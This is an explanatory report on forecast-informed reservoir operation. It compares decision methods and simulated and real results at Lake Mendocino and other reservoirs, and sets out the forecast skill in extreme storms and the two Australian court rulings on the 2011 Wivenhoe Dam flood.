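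Delaney and colleagues conclude that even their chosen curve is "likely overfitted", meaning it fits the storms in the record too closely. Adding more extreme storms would help, but not with this formula, because many more curves would spill and the veto would favor the most cautious ones, which would waste water. The hindcasts also tended to underestimate inflow from December to March. A curve that works well with those forecasts may already compensate for the error, so an improved forecast model would probably need a new curve.

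### Model predictive control

EFO sets aside as many members as the tolerance curve allows and plans for the rest. In model predictive control, a program instead weighs all of the members. It scores possible release schedules over the whole forecast period, picks the best and applies only the first day's release. The next day it moves the period forward by a day and repeats the calculation. CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version for Lake Oroville, a much larger Californian reservoir. This version penalises schedules that bring the lake close to spilling or draw it down too far.

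In a small example, a lake holds 105,000 acre-feet and a storm may arrive on day 3. The river below can take 4,000 acre-feet a day on days 1 and 2, and nothing on day 3. Five equally likely forecasts put the storm's inflow at 0, 2,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 16,000 acre-feet. The penalty is 10 points for each 1,000 acre-feet above 111,000 after the storm, and 1 point for each 1,000 below 105,000.

| Total release on days 1 and 2 (acre-feet) | Average penalty, lake too high | Average penalty, lake too low | Total |
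|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 0 | 28.0 |
| 4,000 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| 8,000 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

The best plan is to release 8,000 acre-feet, which takes both days, so the operator releases 4,000 today. If tomorrow's forecast shows at most 3,000 acre-feet of inflow, the program will cancel the second release, because the lake already has room for that much water.

If the penalty for a high lake is 2 points instead of 10, the totals become 5.6, 3.6 and 4.0, so the best plan is to release 4,000 acre-feet. The operator can release all of that tomorrow, and so can wait a day for a better forecast without penalty. A program finds the option to wait only if its designers let later releases depend on later forecasts, for example by arranging the ensemble members in a tree that branches as new information arrives.

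Someone has to choose the penalties, which serve the same purpose as W and D in the previous section. CW3E reports that this choice often affected the results more than the choice of operating rule.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches by optimising the release under a hard limit on risk, such as allowing no more than 5 percent of the forecast members to show a flood downstream. This limit is called a chance constraint. *Simplified Approach to Mixed-Integer Chance-Constrained Optimization with Ensemble Streamflow Forecasts* (2023) applies one to Hume Dam in Australia. Each member needs a yes-or-no decision about whether to protect against it, so the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of members. To avoid searching them all, the study ranks the members to settle those decisions first, then solves for the release. EFO's risk tolerance curve works much like 15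 chance constraints, one for each lead time, and EFO also meets them by ranking.

### A rule based on total inflow

The CW3E comparison also includes a much simpler rule, based on the total inflow forecast for the next one to five days. The operator adds up each member's inflow over the period and uses the 70th percentile, the value that 70 percent of the totals don't exceed, to decide whether to release water. CW3E notes that this resembles methods already under study for updates to dam manuals.

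In the ten-member table, the gains in storage by day 5 range from 1,000 to 7,000 acre-feet, and the seventh-lowest is 3,000. A simple rule is to keep 3,000 acre-feet free below the threshold, which allows the lake to hold 108,000. It holds 100,000, so the operator releases nothing under this rule but 864 cfs under EFO. The results differ because the storm in members I and J is more than five days away.

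Waiting isn't necessarily a mistake. After day 5, the operator would still have days 6 and 7 to make room for member I's storm, but would have to release about 3,000 cfs instead of 864. The bigger worry is that if only two of the ten members still showed the storm by then, the 70th percentile would not reflect it and the operator would still hold the water. Under EFO, the operator would release water, because EFO allows no risk at such short lead times. An operator using the simpler percentile rule needs forecasts that agree by that point, or a safety margin elsewhere in the manual.

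### What the Lake Mendocino manual adopted

A new manual for Lake Mendocino, signed on 22 October 2025, changed the flood control schedules for the first time in the dam's 66 years, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). Operators may now store up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood pool when forecasts and decision tools indicate it is safe. In winter, that raises the storage limit from 68,400 to 80,050 acre-feet. The manual permits the extra storage but doesn't require it, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers said when it announced the draft that its operators would "retain full operational control and authority".

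The decision also relies on a simpler forecast than the one EFO uses. A letter from the Western States Water Council (2026) confirms that the final manual uses five-day National Weather Service forecasts. The Corps's announcement specified deterministic forecasts, which give a single best estimate of the flow without a range of possible values.

A single estimate can hide a serious risk. In the ten-member table, average storage on day 10 is 110,500 acre-feet, just below the threshold, even though two members are far above it. An operator who saw only the average would have no reason to release water.

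### Why not use the full algorithm?

The Corps's announcement doesn't explain the choice, but earlier studies suggest several reasons. In its *Lake Mendocino Full Viability Assessment* (2020), the engineering firm HDR compared EFO with four other plans, including the old rules and a plan based on five-day single-value forecasts that resembles the one the Corps adopted. The five-day plan limited spills and floods at Hopland about as well as EFO, even in the rarest events. It stored less water than EFO, with the lake peaking at about 87,000 acre-feet in a typical year, compared with 97,000 under EFO and 77,000 under the old rules.

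The storage limit also means that a five-day forecast is usually enough, unless the river is already high. Operators releasing 4,000 cfs, with 415 cfs flowing in, can clear 11,650 acre-feet in less than two days. EFO could let the lake hold 42,600 acre-feet more than the old winter limit, which would take about six days to clear at the same rate. An operator who lets that much water build up needs the longer ensemble forecast.

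Human forecasters also check the single-value forecast more closely than the ensemble. Delaney and colleagues explain that forecasters at the river centre adjust their models until the single-value forecast looks credible, without seeing the full ensemble. The risk tolerance curve raises a similar concern, because its developers thought it was probably overfitted. Writing it into a manual that may last for decades would have fixed values they expected to change.

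Finally, operators can use an algorithm without being bound by it. *A Risk-Based Decision Support System for Flood Operations of Lake Mendocino* (Delaney, Konieczki and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool that engineers built to support decisions when the Corps first approved forecast-based operation, for the winter of 2018–19. HDR lists the plan for that winter and the next as a hybrid of EFO and the old rules. RAND argues that forecast-based rules need to be flexible and that operators need tools for understanding the uncertainty. The drawback of this discretion is that two operators could follow the same manual and make different choices from the same forecast.

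The agencies in charge of Folsom Lake, near Sacramento, have gone further and rewritten the flood rules in terms of forecast runoff (Field 2020, *Forecast-Informed Flood Management*). Whitin (2020), of the National Weather Service, reports that ensemble forecasts are now a formal part of Folsom's operations. Field credits both the skill of the forecasts and the characteristics of the reservoir, so a rule that suits Folsom may not suit a smaller lake.

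## How well has forecast-based operation worked?

Lake Mendocino was the first reservoir to use FIRO. Engineers simulated past winters there using hindcasts, and from the winter of 2018–19 they also let operators use forecasts to run the real lake. The simulations cover many more storms, but the results from the real lake also reflect the operators' caution.

### Simulated winters at Lake Mendocino

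The FIRO Steering Committee's *Preliminary Viability Assessment of Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2017) gave the first results. The committee includes the Corps, the county water agency, the weather service and university researchers. Its analysts simulated 1985 to 2010 with 61-member hindcasts and compared how much water the lake held on 30 September, after the dry summer.

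| Operating rule | Median storage on 30 September (acre-feet) | Gain (acre-feet) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 56,220 | – | – |
| Hybrid EFO | 64,853 | 8,633 | 15 |
| EFO | 76,277 | 20,057 | 36 |
| Perfect forecasts | 84,000 | 27,780 | 49 |

The last row shows the upper limit on the gain, from a simulated operator who knew the future inflows. EFO reached 72 percent of that gain with real forecasting skill. The hybrid, which follows EFO but caps lake storage at 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter, reached 31 percent.

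Later studies give smaller percentages for EFO, partly because they measure storage on a different date. CW3E's figure from the 2020 paper that covers the same 26 years is a 33 percent gain in storage on 10 May, the end of the flood season. In *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020) added seven more years of hindcasts, used a different reservoir model, and estimated a gain of 27 percent on the same date.

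The 2017 assessment did not settle whether EFO could provide the extra water without causing more floods. Corps engineers estimated flood damage separately, using three other forecast-based rules, two of which they gave perfect forecasts. Expected damage in the basin stayed at $10.4 million a year under one rule and rose to $10.5 million under the other two. These results were reassuring about forecast-based rules in general, but they did not directly test EFO, the rule that produced the 36 percent.

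Jasperse and colleagues closed this gap by running every rule through the same flood simulation:

| Operating rule | Gain in median 10 May storage | Change in the 1-in-100-year spill | Expected flood damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | – | – | $15.23 million |
| EFO | 27% | −61% | $15.13 million |
| Hybrid EFO | 15% | −79% | $14.94 million |
| Hybrid EFO with earlier spring refill | 20% | −80% | $14.92 million |
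| Five-day single-value forecast | 18% | −61% | $15.20 million |

All four rules stored more water and spilled less, because they let operators lower the lake below the old guide curve before a large storm. Peak flows at Hopland rose by no more than 1 percent at any flood size the team examined.

Total damage fell only slightly on average, because about three-quarters of it occurs at Guerneville, far downstream, and Lake Mendocino and its larger neighbour, Lake Sonoma, together control only 15 percent of the basin above that town. Some outcomes got worse under EFO. Expected damage at Cloverdale rose by about $16,000 a year, or 2 percent, power output at the dam fell by 13 percent, and high water cut off the road to a lakeside campground more often.

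The team valued EFO's benefits at $9.9 million a year and those of the hybrid with early refill at $9.4 million. It recommended the hybrid, which keeps a fixed limit on how high the lake may rise in winter.

### Storms missing from the test

The hindcasts begin in 1985, so they leave out December 1964, when the river at Hopland reached 41,500 cfs, its highest flow since the dam was built. They do include February 1986, the record flood at Guerneville. But even that storm produced a three-day inflow to the lake smaller than the 1-in-50-year level, according to a Corps analysis that Delaney and colleagues cite. The dam's designers expected the lake to reach its spillway about once in 50 years. The simulated years therefore contain no storm that should have made the lake spill, so avoiding spills in those years is a modest achievement.

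To study very rare floods, the river forecast centre scaled up four real storms, from 1986, 1995, 1997 and 2006, to 1-in-200-year and 1-in-500-year floods. The results for these floods rest on the eight artificial events this produced. The centre also scaled up each storm's ensemble forecast, so if forecasters saw the 1986 storm coming, the simulated operator sees the 500-year version coming too. The method therefore can't represent a very large storm that forecasters miss.

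Jasperse and colleagues also tested the rules on two storms in quick succession, using December 2005 and the New Year's flood that followed. The reservoir needs free storage again before the second storm arrives, and all four rules did about as well as in the main simulations.

### Real winters, 2019 to 2026

The Corps approved the first large trial on 1 November 2018. Operators received the hybrid's daily advice and worked within its winter limit. The Corps kept final authority over releases whenever the lake was above the old guide curve.

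The first winter was wet. Operators held extra water for much of the season but drew the lake down sharply in January and February, when forecasts showed storms coming. By mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rules. Operators then released more heavily, and by about 6 April that extra water was gone. Jasperse and colleagues credit both of the first two winters with "substantial end-of-season storage gains", but this contradicts their own account of 2019.

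That winter also brought the trial's first serious forecast failure. Most heavy rain in the region comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that cross the Pacific. In late February 2019, one stalled over the Russian River basin, which forecasters had not foreseen. Guerneville flooded, and operators had less warning than they expected. They kept the lake under control, but the experience made the Corps's San Francisco office reluctant to allow an earlier spring refill the following year, even though simulations had shown that this was the most effective way to store more water.

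Water year 2020 suited the method much better. Ukiah, near the dam, had its third-driest winter in 127 years, and all three atmospheric rivers came before mid-December. Operators kept the early water, and by the end of winter the lake held 19 percent more than it would have under the old rules, or over 11,000 acre-feet. In February, when no rain fell, they also kept about 5,000 acre-feet that came through a tunnel from the Eel River and would have gone to the ocean under the old rules.

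CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations: Russian River Watershed* (2026) puts the total gain of water at 130,500 acre-feet between 2017 and 2026. About 76,000 of that came from Lake Sonoma, which joined the trials in 2023, and about 54,500 from Lake Mendocino. CW3E counts no gain for the drought years of 2021 and 2022, but says water carried over from earlier operations helped keep Lake Mendocino from going dry.

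Lake Mendocino's share averages roughly 5,500 acre-feet a year, about a quarter of the 20,000 that the 2017 simulations gave for EFO. Most of the difference probably comes from the cap on winter storage, since operators never used full EFO. The actual average is closer to the 8,633 acre-feet simulated for the hybrid, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

Cary Talbot and Elissa Yeates, who work on FIRO at the Corps, translate the gains into households and dollars in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations: National Screening Update* (2026):

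| Year | Lakes Mendocino and Sonoma | Prado Dam, southern California |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22,000 homes, $11 million | – |
| 2023 | 48,000 homes, $24 million | – |
| 2024 | 58,000 homes, $29 million | 12,200 homes, $6.1 million |
| 2025 | 50,000 homes, $25 million | – |
| 2026 | 58,000 homes, $29 million | 1,300 homes, $0.7 million |

The total is $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on FIRO research and development. These figures work out at about half an acre-foot per home and $1,000 per acre-foot. The dollar value is therefore the volume of water multiplied by a price, and it doesn't measure how much the water benefited anyone. Prado's gain in 2026 was about a tenth of its gain in 2024, so a single good year is a poor guide to what a reservoir will deliver.

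Comparisons between forecast-based operation and the old rules may also credit forecasts with some water that operators would have kept anyway. Nobody can observe what the lake would have held under the old rules, so analysts simulate an operator who follows the guide curve exactly. Real operators were already more flexible. When Delaney and colleagues checked their model against the years 2000 to 2010, the real lake peaked higher than the simulated one in six of the winters, because operators had let water into the flood pool.

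The real winters are much weaker evidence about rare floods than about water supply. A 1-in-50-year storm has only about a 15 percent chance of occurring in any eight winters, so operators could run a dangerous rule from 2019 to 2026 and probably see nothing go wrong. They have at least practised using forecasts to clear space, which they did five times at Lake Mendocino in water year 2025.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the agencies and researchers who run the programme, although outside experts reviewed both assessments.

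### Extending the method

A team led by the economist Tom Corringham estimated that forecast-based operation of 20 large Californian reservoirs could add about 315,000 acre-feet of water a year, worth $100 million to $200 million. Scripps Institution of Oceanography announced the estimate in August 2026. The added water would be about 3.5 percent of the nine million acre-feet of new supply that California wants to identify by 2040, but only about 1.5 percent of the reservoirs' combined capacity. By comparison, the extra space at Lake Mendocino is 10 percent of what the lake holds at its spillway.

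The estimate rises to nearly 500,000 acre-feet in wet years, when Californians need extra water least. At Lake Mendocino, forecast-based operation produced no lasting gain in the wet winter of 2019 but a large one in the dry winter of 2020. Water saved in a wet year helps only if the reservoir can hold it until a dry one. The team also considered a gain of 5 percent of capacity, or about a million acre-feet, but said that reaching it could require better forecasts and some construction. It recommended studying each reservoir separately before anyone relies on the totals.

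The Water Resources Development Act of 2024 directs the Corps to include FIRO "to the maximum extent practicable" whenever it updates a reservoir's manual. Talbot and Yeates list 20 dams as implementation sites: 13 in Oregon, six in California and one in Washington. To choose more, the Corps and CW3E are screening reservoirs nationwide. They look for accurate forecasts, a short enough lead time, competing uses for the water, a problem that flexibility could solve, and local agencies willing to cooperate. A full assessment of one site takes about four years, and a fast one takes about two.

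Forecast quality varies a great deal across the country. Talbot and Yeates compare regions by the critical success index, which counts how often forecasters caught an event:

index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

The formula leaves out correct inaction, because otherwise a long run of dry days would make any forecast look good. For the heaviest 5 percent of rainfall, one to three days ahead, the index is highest in the West, where mountains and atmospheric rivers make heavy rain more predictable. It is also fairly high in New England and the Mid-Atlantic, but lower in the central states and the Southeast, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the rain. Lake Mendocino is therefore a favourable case, and its results may not carry over to a reservoir in Georgia or Kansas.

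Japan has used pre-release much more widely than the United States, mostly to make room for typhoon rain, while the American trials mostly aimed to keep water. Before Typhoon Nanmadol in 2022, 129 reservoirs released water, which shows that a country can coordinate such releases on a large scale. That count doesn't measure how much flooding the releases prevented, which would require a comparison with the same storm and fuller reservoirs. The Japanese simulation described earlier can't show this either, because it didn't use real forecasts.

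### A test on small German reservoirs

*Forecast-based operation of re-purposed small reservoirs for floods, farms, and (low) flows* (Ho, Lang and Ehret, 2025) used archived forecasts to study 30 reservoirs in Baden-Württemberg, in south-western Germany, that operators use mainly to catch floods. It tested whether each reservoir could also store water for farms or for rivers in dry weather if operators emptied it when a forecast showed a flood.

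The team fed the weather service's original forecasts from 2010 to 2021 into the state's streamflow model and produced a new 24-hour forecast for every hour. It then tried 1,000 versions of the release rule at each reservoir, varying how large a forecast inflow triggered a release, how fast the water went out, and how much inflow the reservoir needed before it started storing water. The team rejected any version that added to flooding and kept the one that provided the most water.

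Forecast-based operation still worked for most reservoirs. Compared with perfect knowledge of the future, the median loss of benefit was 13 percentage points for supporting rivers and zero for irrigation. But some reservoirs lost all of their benefit, and at some no version of the rule passed the flood test. With perfect knowledge, 14 reservoirs could remove more than 70 percent of the river shortage, but only seven could with real forecasts.

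It would be natural to blame forecast errors, but the largest changes came at reservoirs where the forecasts scored well. Ho and colleagues found that the best predictor was the combined rate of hits, misses and false alarms, which is high wherever floods are frequent. The Rehnenmühle reservoir is an extreme case. Of its 105,193 hourly forecasts, 64 percent were hits, fewer than 2 percent were misses and just over 1 percent were false alarms. The forecasts were nearly always right, and what they correctly showed was that the reservoir had to be empty most of the time. (These are counts of forecasts, not of floods, so one long flood adds many hits.)

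Much of the remaining loss came from the timing of forecast errors. Some reservoirs lost 20 to 40 percent of their benefit even though hits, misses and false alarms together made up less than 2 percent of forecasts. One false alarm can empty a small reservoir just before a dry spell, and it can't refill until the next high flow. A season's average accuracy doesn't show this, so the team advises water managers to simulate each reservoir instead of judging it by forecast scores. Without such a simulation, the American screening, which begins with forecast skill, could reject some suitable reservoirs and accept some unsuitable ones.

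The flood test in this study was weaker than it sounds. Eleven of the 30 reservoirs had no flood in the 12 years, so almost any rule would have passed there. The team also used the same 12 years to choose each rule and to score it, whereas Delaney and colleagues held some years back for testing. This matters because the rules that provided the most water were aggressive. Most released nothing until forecast inflow reached at least 80 percent of the flooding limit. The cautious rules passed the flood test much more often but provided little water.

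### How good are the forecasts in extreme storms?

Forecasts for Lake Mendocino are good on an ordinary winter day. Jasperse and colleagues compared forecast and actual inflow from 2005 to 2017 and found that the forecasts explained 84 percent of the variation in daily inflow one day ahead and 53 percent five days ahead. Forecasts of total inflow over five days explained 83 percent of the variation, because a storm that arrives half a day late makes the daily forecasts wrong but hardly changes the five-day total.

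Inflows from the largest storms are harder to forecast. Reynolds, Sellars and colleagues (2016), in *Development of Forecast Information Requirements and Assessment of Current Forecast Skill*, calculated the critical success index for inflows of different sizes. The index stayed above 0.5 for all five days of the forecast for the largest tenth of daily inflows, and for three days for the largest twentieth. For the largest hundredth, it fell quickly after the first day.

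Operators need about five days' notice to release 10,000 acre-feet before a storm. The Steering Committee estimated that the release takes about two days and that the water needs another two or three to pass Guerneville. Forecasters can often tell operators five days ahead that a wet period is coming, but not that it will be one of the biggest storms on record.

Forecasts of dry weather are more dependable, and much of the water gained so far depends on them. Between 2000 and 2017, forecasters correctly predicted 97 percent of days with less than an inch of rain. That figure overstates their skill, since most days are dry and someone who always predicted dry weather would never miss a dry day. The size of the worst error is a more useful measure. Reynolds and colleagues found that the worst error after a forecast without heavy rain was three inches of unexpected rain, which brought about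 5,000 acre-feet into the lake. The flood pool has ample room for that in most winters, even when operators are holding extra water.

Errors in big storms can be much larger. In the five days around 25 January 2008, forecasters underestimated inflow by about 9,700 acre-feet, enough to fill more than four-fifths of the extra space that Lake Mendocino's operators are now allowed to use. In December 2014, forecasts made one to three days ahead for the river at Guerneville ranged from four feet below flood stage to six feet above it. The river peaked about two feet above flood stage. The weather models had poorly simulated a small disturbance that formed offshore along the atmospheric river and changed where and how long the rain fell.

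Jasperse and colleagues also found that forecasts were too low, on average, for storms that turned out larger than a 1-in-2-year event. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable when the largest storms are picked out afterwards, because even a well-calibrated forecast rarely puts its best estimate at the extreme.

Delaney and colleagues used a test that avoids this problem. They ranked each observed inflow among the 61 members of its ensemble, which leaves 62 possible positions. If the ensemble is reliable, the observed inflow lands in each position equally often, about 1.6 percent of the time. From December to March, at lead times of one to six days, it landed near the top far too often, so the hindcasts were systematically too dry. The bias was smaller at longer lead times and when the ensemble predicted a very large inflow, which is when operators make their biggest releases.

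The 2016 risk tolerance curve accepts no risk for the first six days. Real inflow exceeds all the ensemble members more often at those lead times than at longer ones, so the true risk can be above zero even when the forecast risk is zero.

Forecasts in daily use are probably better than the hindcasts. Since about 2012, the river forecast centre has used its forecasters' rain estimates for the first three days of the ensemble. These estimates are clearly more accurate than the older weather model used for the hindcasts. Reynolds and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of the heaviest three-day and five-day rainfalls were more than an inch too low in the early 2000s, and that this error had nearly disappeared by 2016. Aircraft now also drop instruments into atmospheric rivers over the Pacific to improve the starting conditions for weather models. Crews flew 68 such missions in the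 2026 water year.

The shortage of extreme storms in the record also limits machine-learning weather models such as GenCast, and collecting more data can't quickly fix it. These models learn from past weather, which includes few storms of the size that matters most to a dam. A high average score over thousands of ordinary days is weak evidence of how well a model will forecast a storm larger than any in its training data. An operator who wants to rely on such a model needs to see how it did on the largest storms that its developers kept out of training, and most reservoirs will have only a handful of these.

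## Why did two courts disagree about Wivenhoe Dam?

No extreme storm has yet tested forecast-based operation at Lake Mendocino, but one hit Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, in January 2011. Four engineers held back water while the rain forecasts got worse, then had to release a very large amount when the rivers below the dam were already flooding. Large parts of Brisbane and the nearby city of Ipswich went under water.

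About 6,870 people and businesses joined a class action and won. A judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found the engineers negligent in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed that result for Seqwater, the public body that owns the dam, in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). Both courts held that the engineers had to take rain forecasts into account. They disagreed about how badly a public authority must act before it is liable, and about one step in the dam's operating manual.

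### The dam and its manual

Wivenhoe's conservation pool ends at a lake level of 67.0 metres, which the manual calls the full supply level. The flood pool lies above it, and between 67 and 75.5 metres the lake can hold 1,160,000 megalitres of floodwater (a megalitre is 1,000 cubic metres), about eight times what Lake Mendocino holds when filled to its spillway. At 75.7 metres, water starts to wash away the first of three fuse plugs, embankments built to erode before the lake can rise over the main dam. Engineers can't control the outflow after that. The lake drains to 67 metres, and the dam has no flood pool until someone rebuilds the plug.

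Only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies above the dam. Two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the river below it. Released water takes about 16 hours to reach the gauge at Moggill, where the river enters the city, and another 10 to reach the centre. Homes start to flood when the flow at Moggill passes 4,000 cubic metres a second (m³/s), or about 141,000 cfs.

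The manual, which the engineers had helped to write in 2009, ranked their objectives. The first was to keep the dam from failing, the second was to protect urban areas, and the third was to limit disruption to rural life. Having a full conservation pool at the end of the flood ranked below these. The engineers had to predict the lake's peak level and choose a strategy to match.

| Strategy | Predicted peak level | Main aim | Limit on flow |
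|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Up to 68.5 m | Keep low rural bridges open | Release of 1,900 m³/s at most |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city | 3,500 m³/s at Lowood, just below the dam |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Save the dam | No fixed limit |

Under the manual, they had to base these predictions on the "best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time". Much of the litigation was about what that phrase required.

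### What the engineers did

By early January 2011, months of rain had saturated the catchment. The engineers had released floodwater through much of December. On 2 January, with the lake at 67.1 metres, the engineer on duty ended the flood operation and closed the gates, leaving an outflow of about 50 m³/s.

The table gives conditions at 11 a.m. unless it lists another time. The one-day and four-day forecasts are separate products issued at different hours, so they don't always match.

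| January | Lake level (m) | Inflow (m³/s) | Release (m³/s) | One-day forecast (mm) | Four-day forecast (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.10 | 143 | 112 | under 5 to 10 | 1–10 |
| 3 | 67.16 | 78 | 50 | 5–10 | 50–100 |
| 4 | 67.18 | 44 | 50 | 10–20 | 75–150 |
| 5 | 67.24 | 24 | 50 | 20–30 | 50–100 |
| 6 | 67.34 | 177 | 50 | 30–50 | 50–125 |
| 7 | 67.81 | 2,225 | 50 | 20–30 | 50–150 |
| 8 | 68.59 | 1,399 | 1,085 | 30–50 | 100–300 |
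| 9 | 68.54 | 1,646 | 1,332 | 40–60 | 75–300 |
| 10 | 71.95 | 8,059 | 2,044 | 50–100 | 75–225 |
| 11 (10 a.m.) | 74.10 | 9,606 | 3,533 | over 100 | 40–120 |
| 11 (7 p.m.) | 74.97 | 6,876 | 7,464 | – | – |

Engineers declared a new flood event at 7 a.m. on 6 January but did not open the gates until the afternoon of the 7th. By then the natural flow below the dam had already covered Burtons Bridge, one of the low crossings. Over the next two days the engineers released roughly 1,300 m³/s, which kept the other bridges open. The lake passed 68.5 metres, the top of the range for W1, at 8 a.m. on the 8th.

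On 9 January, 124 to 210 mm of rain fell on the three catchments above the dams, although the one-day forecast was 40 to 60 mm. At 8 a.m. on 10 January, water was flowing into the lake at 10,100 m³/s. The engineers put off a larger release that day because they worried that a combined flow of more than 3,500 m³/s at Moggill might flood houses, although the manual's figure was 4,000 m³/s. That afternoon, flash floods killed people in the Lockyer valley, which the dam does not control.

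When the lake passed 74 metres on 11 January, the safety of the dam took priority. The engineers began opening the gates further at about 8 a.m. Inflow peaked at 11,600 m³/s at 1 p.m. The release peaked at 7,464 m³/s at 7 p.m., when the lake steadied 73 centimetres below the first fuse plug. The river at Moggill peaked early the next afternoon, at 10,420 to 10,700 m³/s. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), between 39 and 51 percent of that flow came from Wivenhoe. On those figures, more than 5,000 m³/s came from elsewhere, so some homes would probably have flooded even if the dam had released nothing.

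### The trial: why the judge found negligence

The lead plaintiff, a family company whose sports shop had flooded, argued that the engineers should have released water ahead of the forecast rain. The defendants answered that forecasts were too uncertain to justify doing so. They said engineers should base releases on "rain on the ground", meaning rain that had already fallen, and use forecasts for general awareness and for reducing releases when the rivers downstream were likely to rise.

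The two methods produced very different estimates of how much water would flow into the lake. On 8 January, experts who counted only rain on the ground estimated about 160,000 megalitres. Adding the four-day forecast raised the estimate to 468,000, 935,000 or 1,048,000, depending on the expert and on how much rain they assumed the soil would absorb. At 68.5 metres, the lake had room for about 739,000 megalitres before it reached 74. An engineer relying on rain on the ground would have expected a manageable flood, but under two of the three forecast-based estimates the lake would have passed 74 metres if nobody released water. The lowest of the three used the flood engineers' own assumption about the soil, so the forecast was only part of the uncertainty.

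The trial judge thought the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts. It mentioned them twelve times, and the experts agreed that engineers must follow a dam's manual even if they dislike it. He held that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast. The one-day forecast was more accurate but too short for a catchment of this size, and the eight-day forecast was too unreliable to be compulsory. The engineers had planned releases only 12 to 15 hours ahead. They had also treated forecast rain inconsistently, assuming none would fall above the dams while allowing for rain below them that might restrict releases.

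He also found that they had put the manual's priorities in the wrong order. During the flood they never made a release that submerged a bridge, even when the forecasts pointed to a serious risk to the city.

Water below full supply level belongs to the conservation pool, and the defendants argued that the law forbade releasing it to make room for a flood. They pointed to American dams where such releases are not allowed. But Seqwater had itself obtained permission for such releases in 2010. The judge held that a competent engineer would have lowered the lake below full supply level, but by no more than the rain in the one-day forecast was expected to refill. With that limit, little water would have been lost if the rain had not come, and the judge thought it almost certain that the lake would be full or nearly full at the end of the flood.

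He applied the standard of a reasonably competent flood engineer. Section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act sets a more lenient test for public authorities, but he held that it didn't apply because the claim rested on the engineers' own negligence, for which their employers were vicariously liable, and an engineer is not a public authority. He also rejected a defence based on accepted professional practice, because nobody had shown that ignoring the manual was accepted practice.

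One of the four engineers had been on duty only briefly, but the judge held that his failures counted because all four engineers' breaches were together enough to cause the damage. Each employer was therefore liable: Seqwater for two of the engineers, the state-owned company SunWater for the senior engineer, and the State of Queensland for the fourth. Later orders assigned them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the damages, respectively.

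### The appeal: why Seqwater was not liable

Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiff's law firm, reports that a judge approved a settlement with SunWater and the State on 4 May 2021, which left Seqwater as the only party appealing.

The Court of Appeal first held that section 36 did apply. Seqwater could operate the dam only through its engineers, so their decisions were its own use of public powers. Under that section an authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly think it reasonable. The court set out four grades of conduct:

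1. The right choice, even though harm was foreseeable.
2. An error of judgment that was still reasonable.
3. Something a careful person would not have done.
4. Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable.

Ordinary negligence begins at the third grade. Under section 36, liability begins only at the fourth.

The court then turned to the manual. The trial judge had read it as requiring engineers to predict the lake's peak level as if they would release no water. He reasoned that the method would otherwise be circular, because the planned release would determine the predicted level, the level would determine the strategy, and the strategy would limit the release. Two engineers facing the same lake could then end up with different strategies.

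The appeal judges thought this reading made little sense during a real flood. If the lake stands at 68 metres, 500 m³/s flows in for four days, and the engineers release 500 m³/s, the level doesn't change. But a forecast that assumes the gates are shut adds about 172,800 megalitres to the lake, which takes the predicted level past 68.5 metres. The engineers must then switch their main aim from keeping bridges open to protecting the city, even though the city is in no danger. As for the circularity, engineers repeat the calculation throughout a flood, and each answer naturally depends on the releases they have already made.

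Counsel for the plaintiff answered that a higher strategy did not force engineers to release more water, but allowed them to if the forecast got worse. The court replied that this would blur the priorities that the manual was supposed to make clear.

This part of the ruling weakened the plaintiff's case the most. All ten alternative flood plans prepared by the plaintiff's expert, the American civil engineer Ronald Christensen, assumed no releases when choosing a strategy. The trial judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January relied on the same assumption. Without it, the evidence no longer showed that a competent engineer had to choose a higher strategy on those days.

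The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge, against Seqwater, that engineers had to use forecast rain and should have considered the four-day forecast. But it gave them more discretion than the trial judge had in deciding how to respond. The manual said that "peak outflow should generally not exceed peak inflow". The trial judge took "peak inflow" to mean the peak forecast for the whole flood, which would permit a large pre-release. If it meant the highest inflow so far, engineers could slow the lake's rise but could hardly lower it before the storm. The appeal judges preferred the first reading but thought a reasonable engineer could have adopted the second.

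The appeal judges also held that engineers were allowed to go below full supply level but had no duty to do so. When the duty engineer ended the December operation, the forecast was for less than 10 mm of rain over one day and at most 10 mm over four days. The lake was 10 centimetres above full supply level, which is small given that the manual works in steps of 25 centimetres. After that, the manual barred anyone from opening the gates for flood control until the lake passed 67.25 metres. This removed the basis for the plan the trial judge had relied on to show that earlier releases would have prevented damage.

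Finally, the court considered that the engineers had worked as a team, deciding by consensus and following the strategy set by the senior engineer, whom SunWater employed. Seqwater's two engineers had not acted unreasonably, in the section 36 sense, by going along with that strategy. But the court rejected Seqwater's attempt to divide the flood into separate shifts, because a team that decides together shares responsibility for any breach. Because SunWater settled, the court did not have to rule on whether SunWater was liable for the senior engineer's decisions.

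In 2022 the High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal, which left the 2021 judgment in place.

### What earlier releases might have achieved

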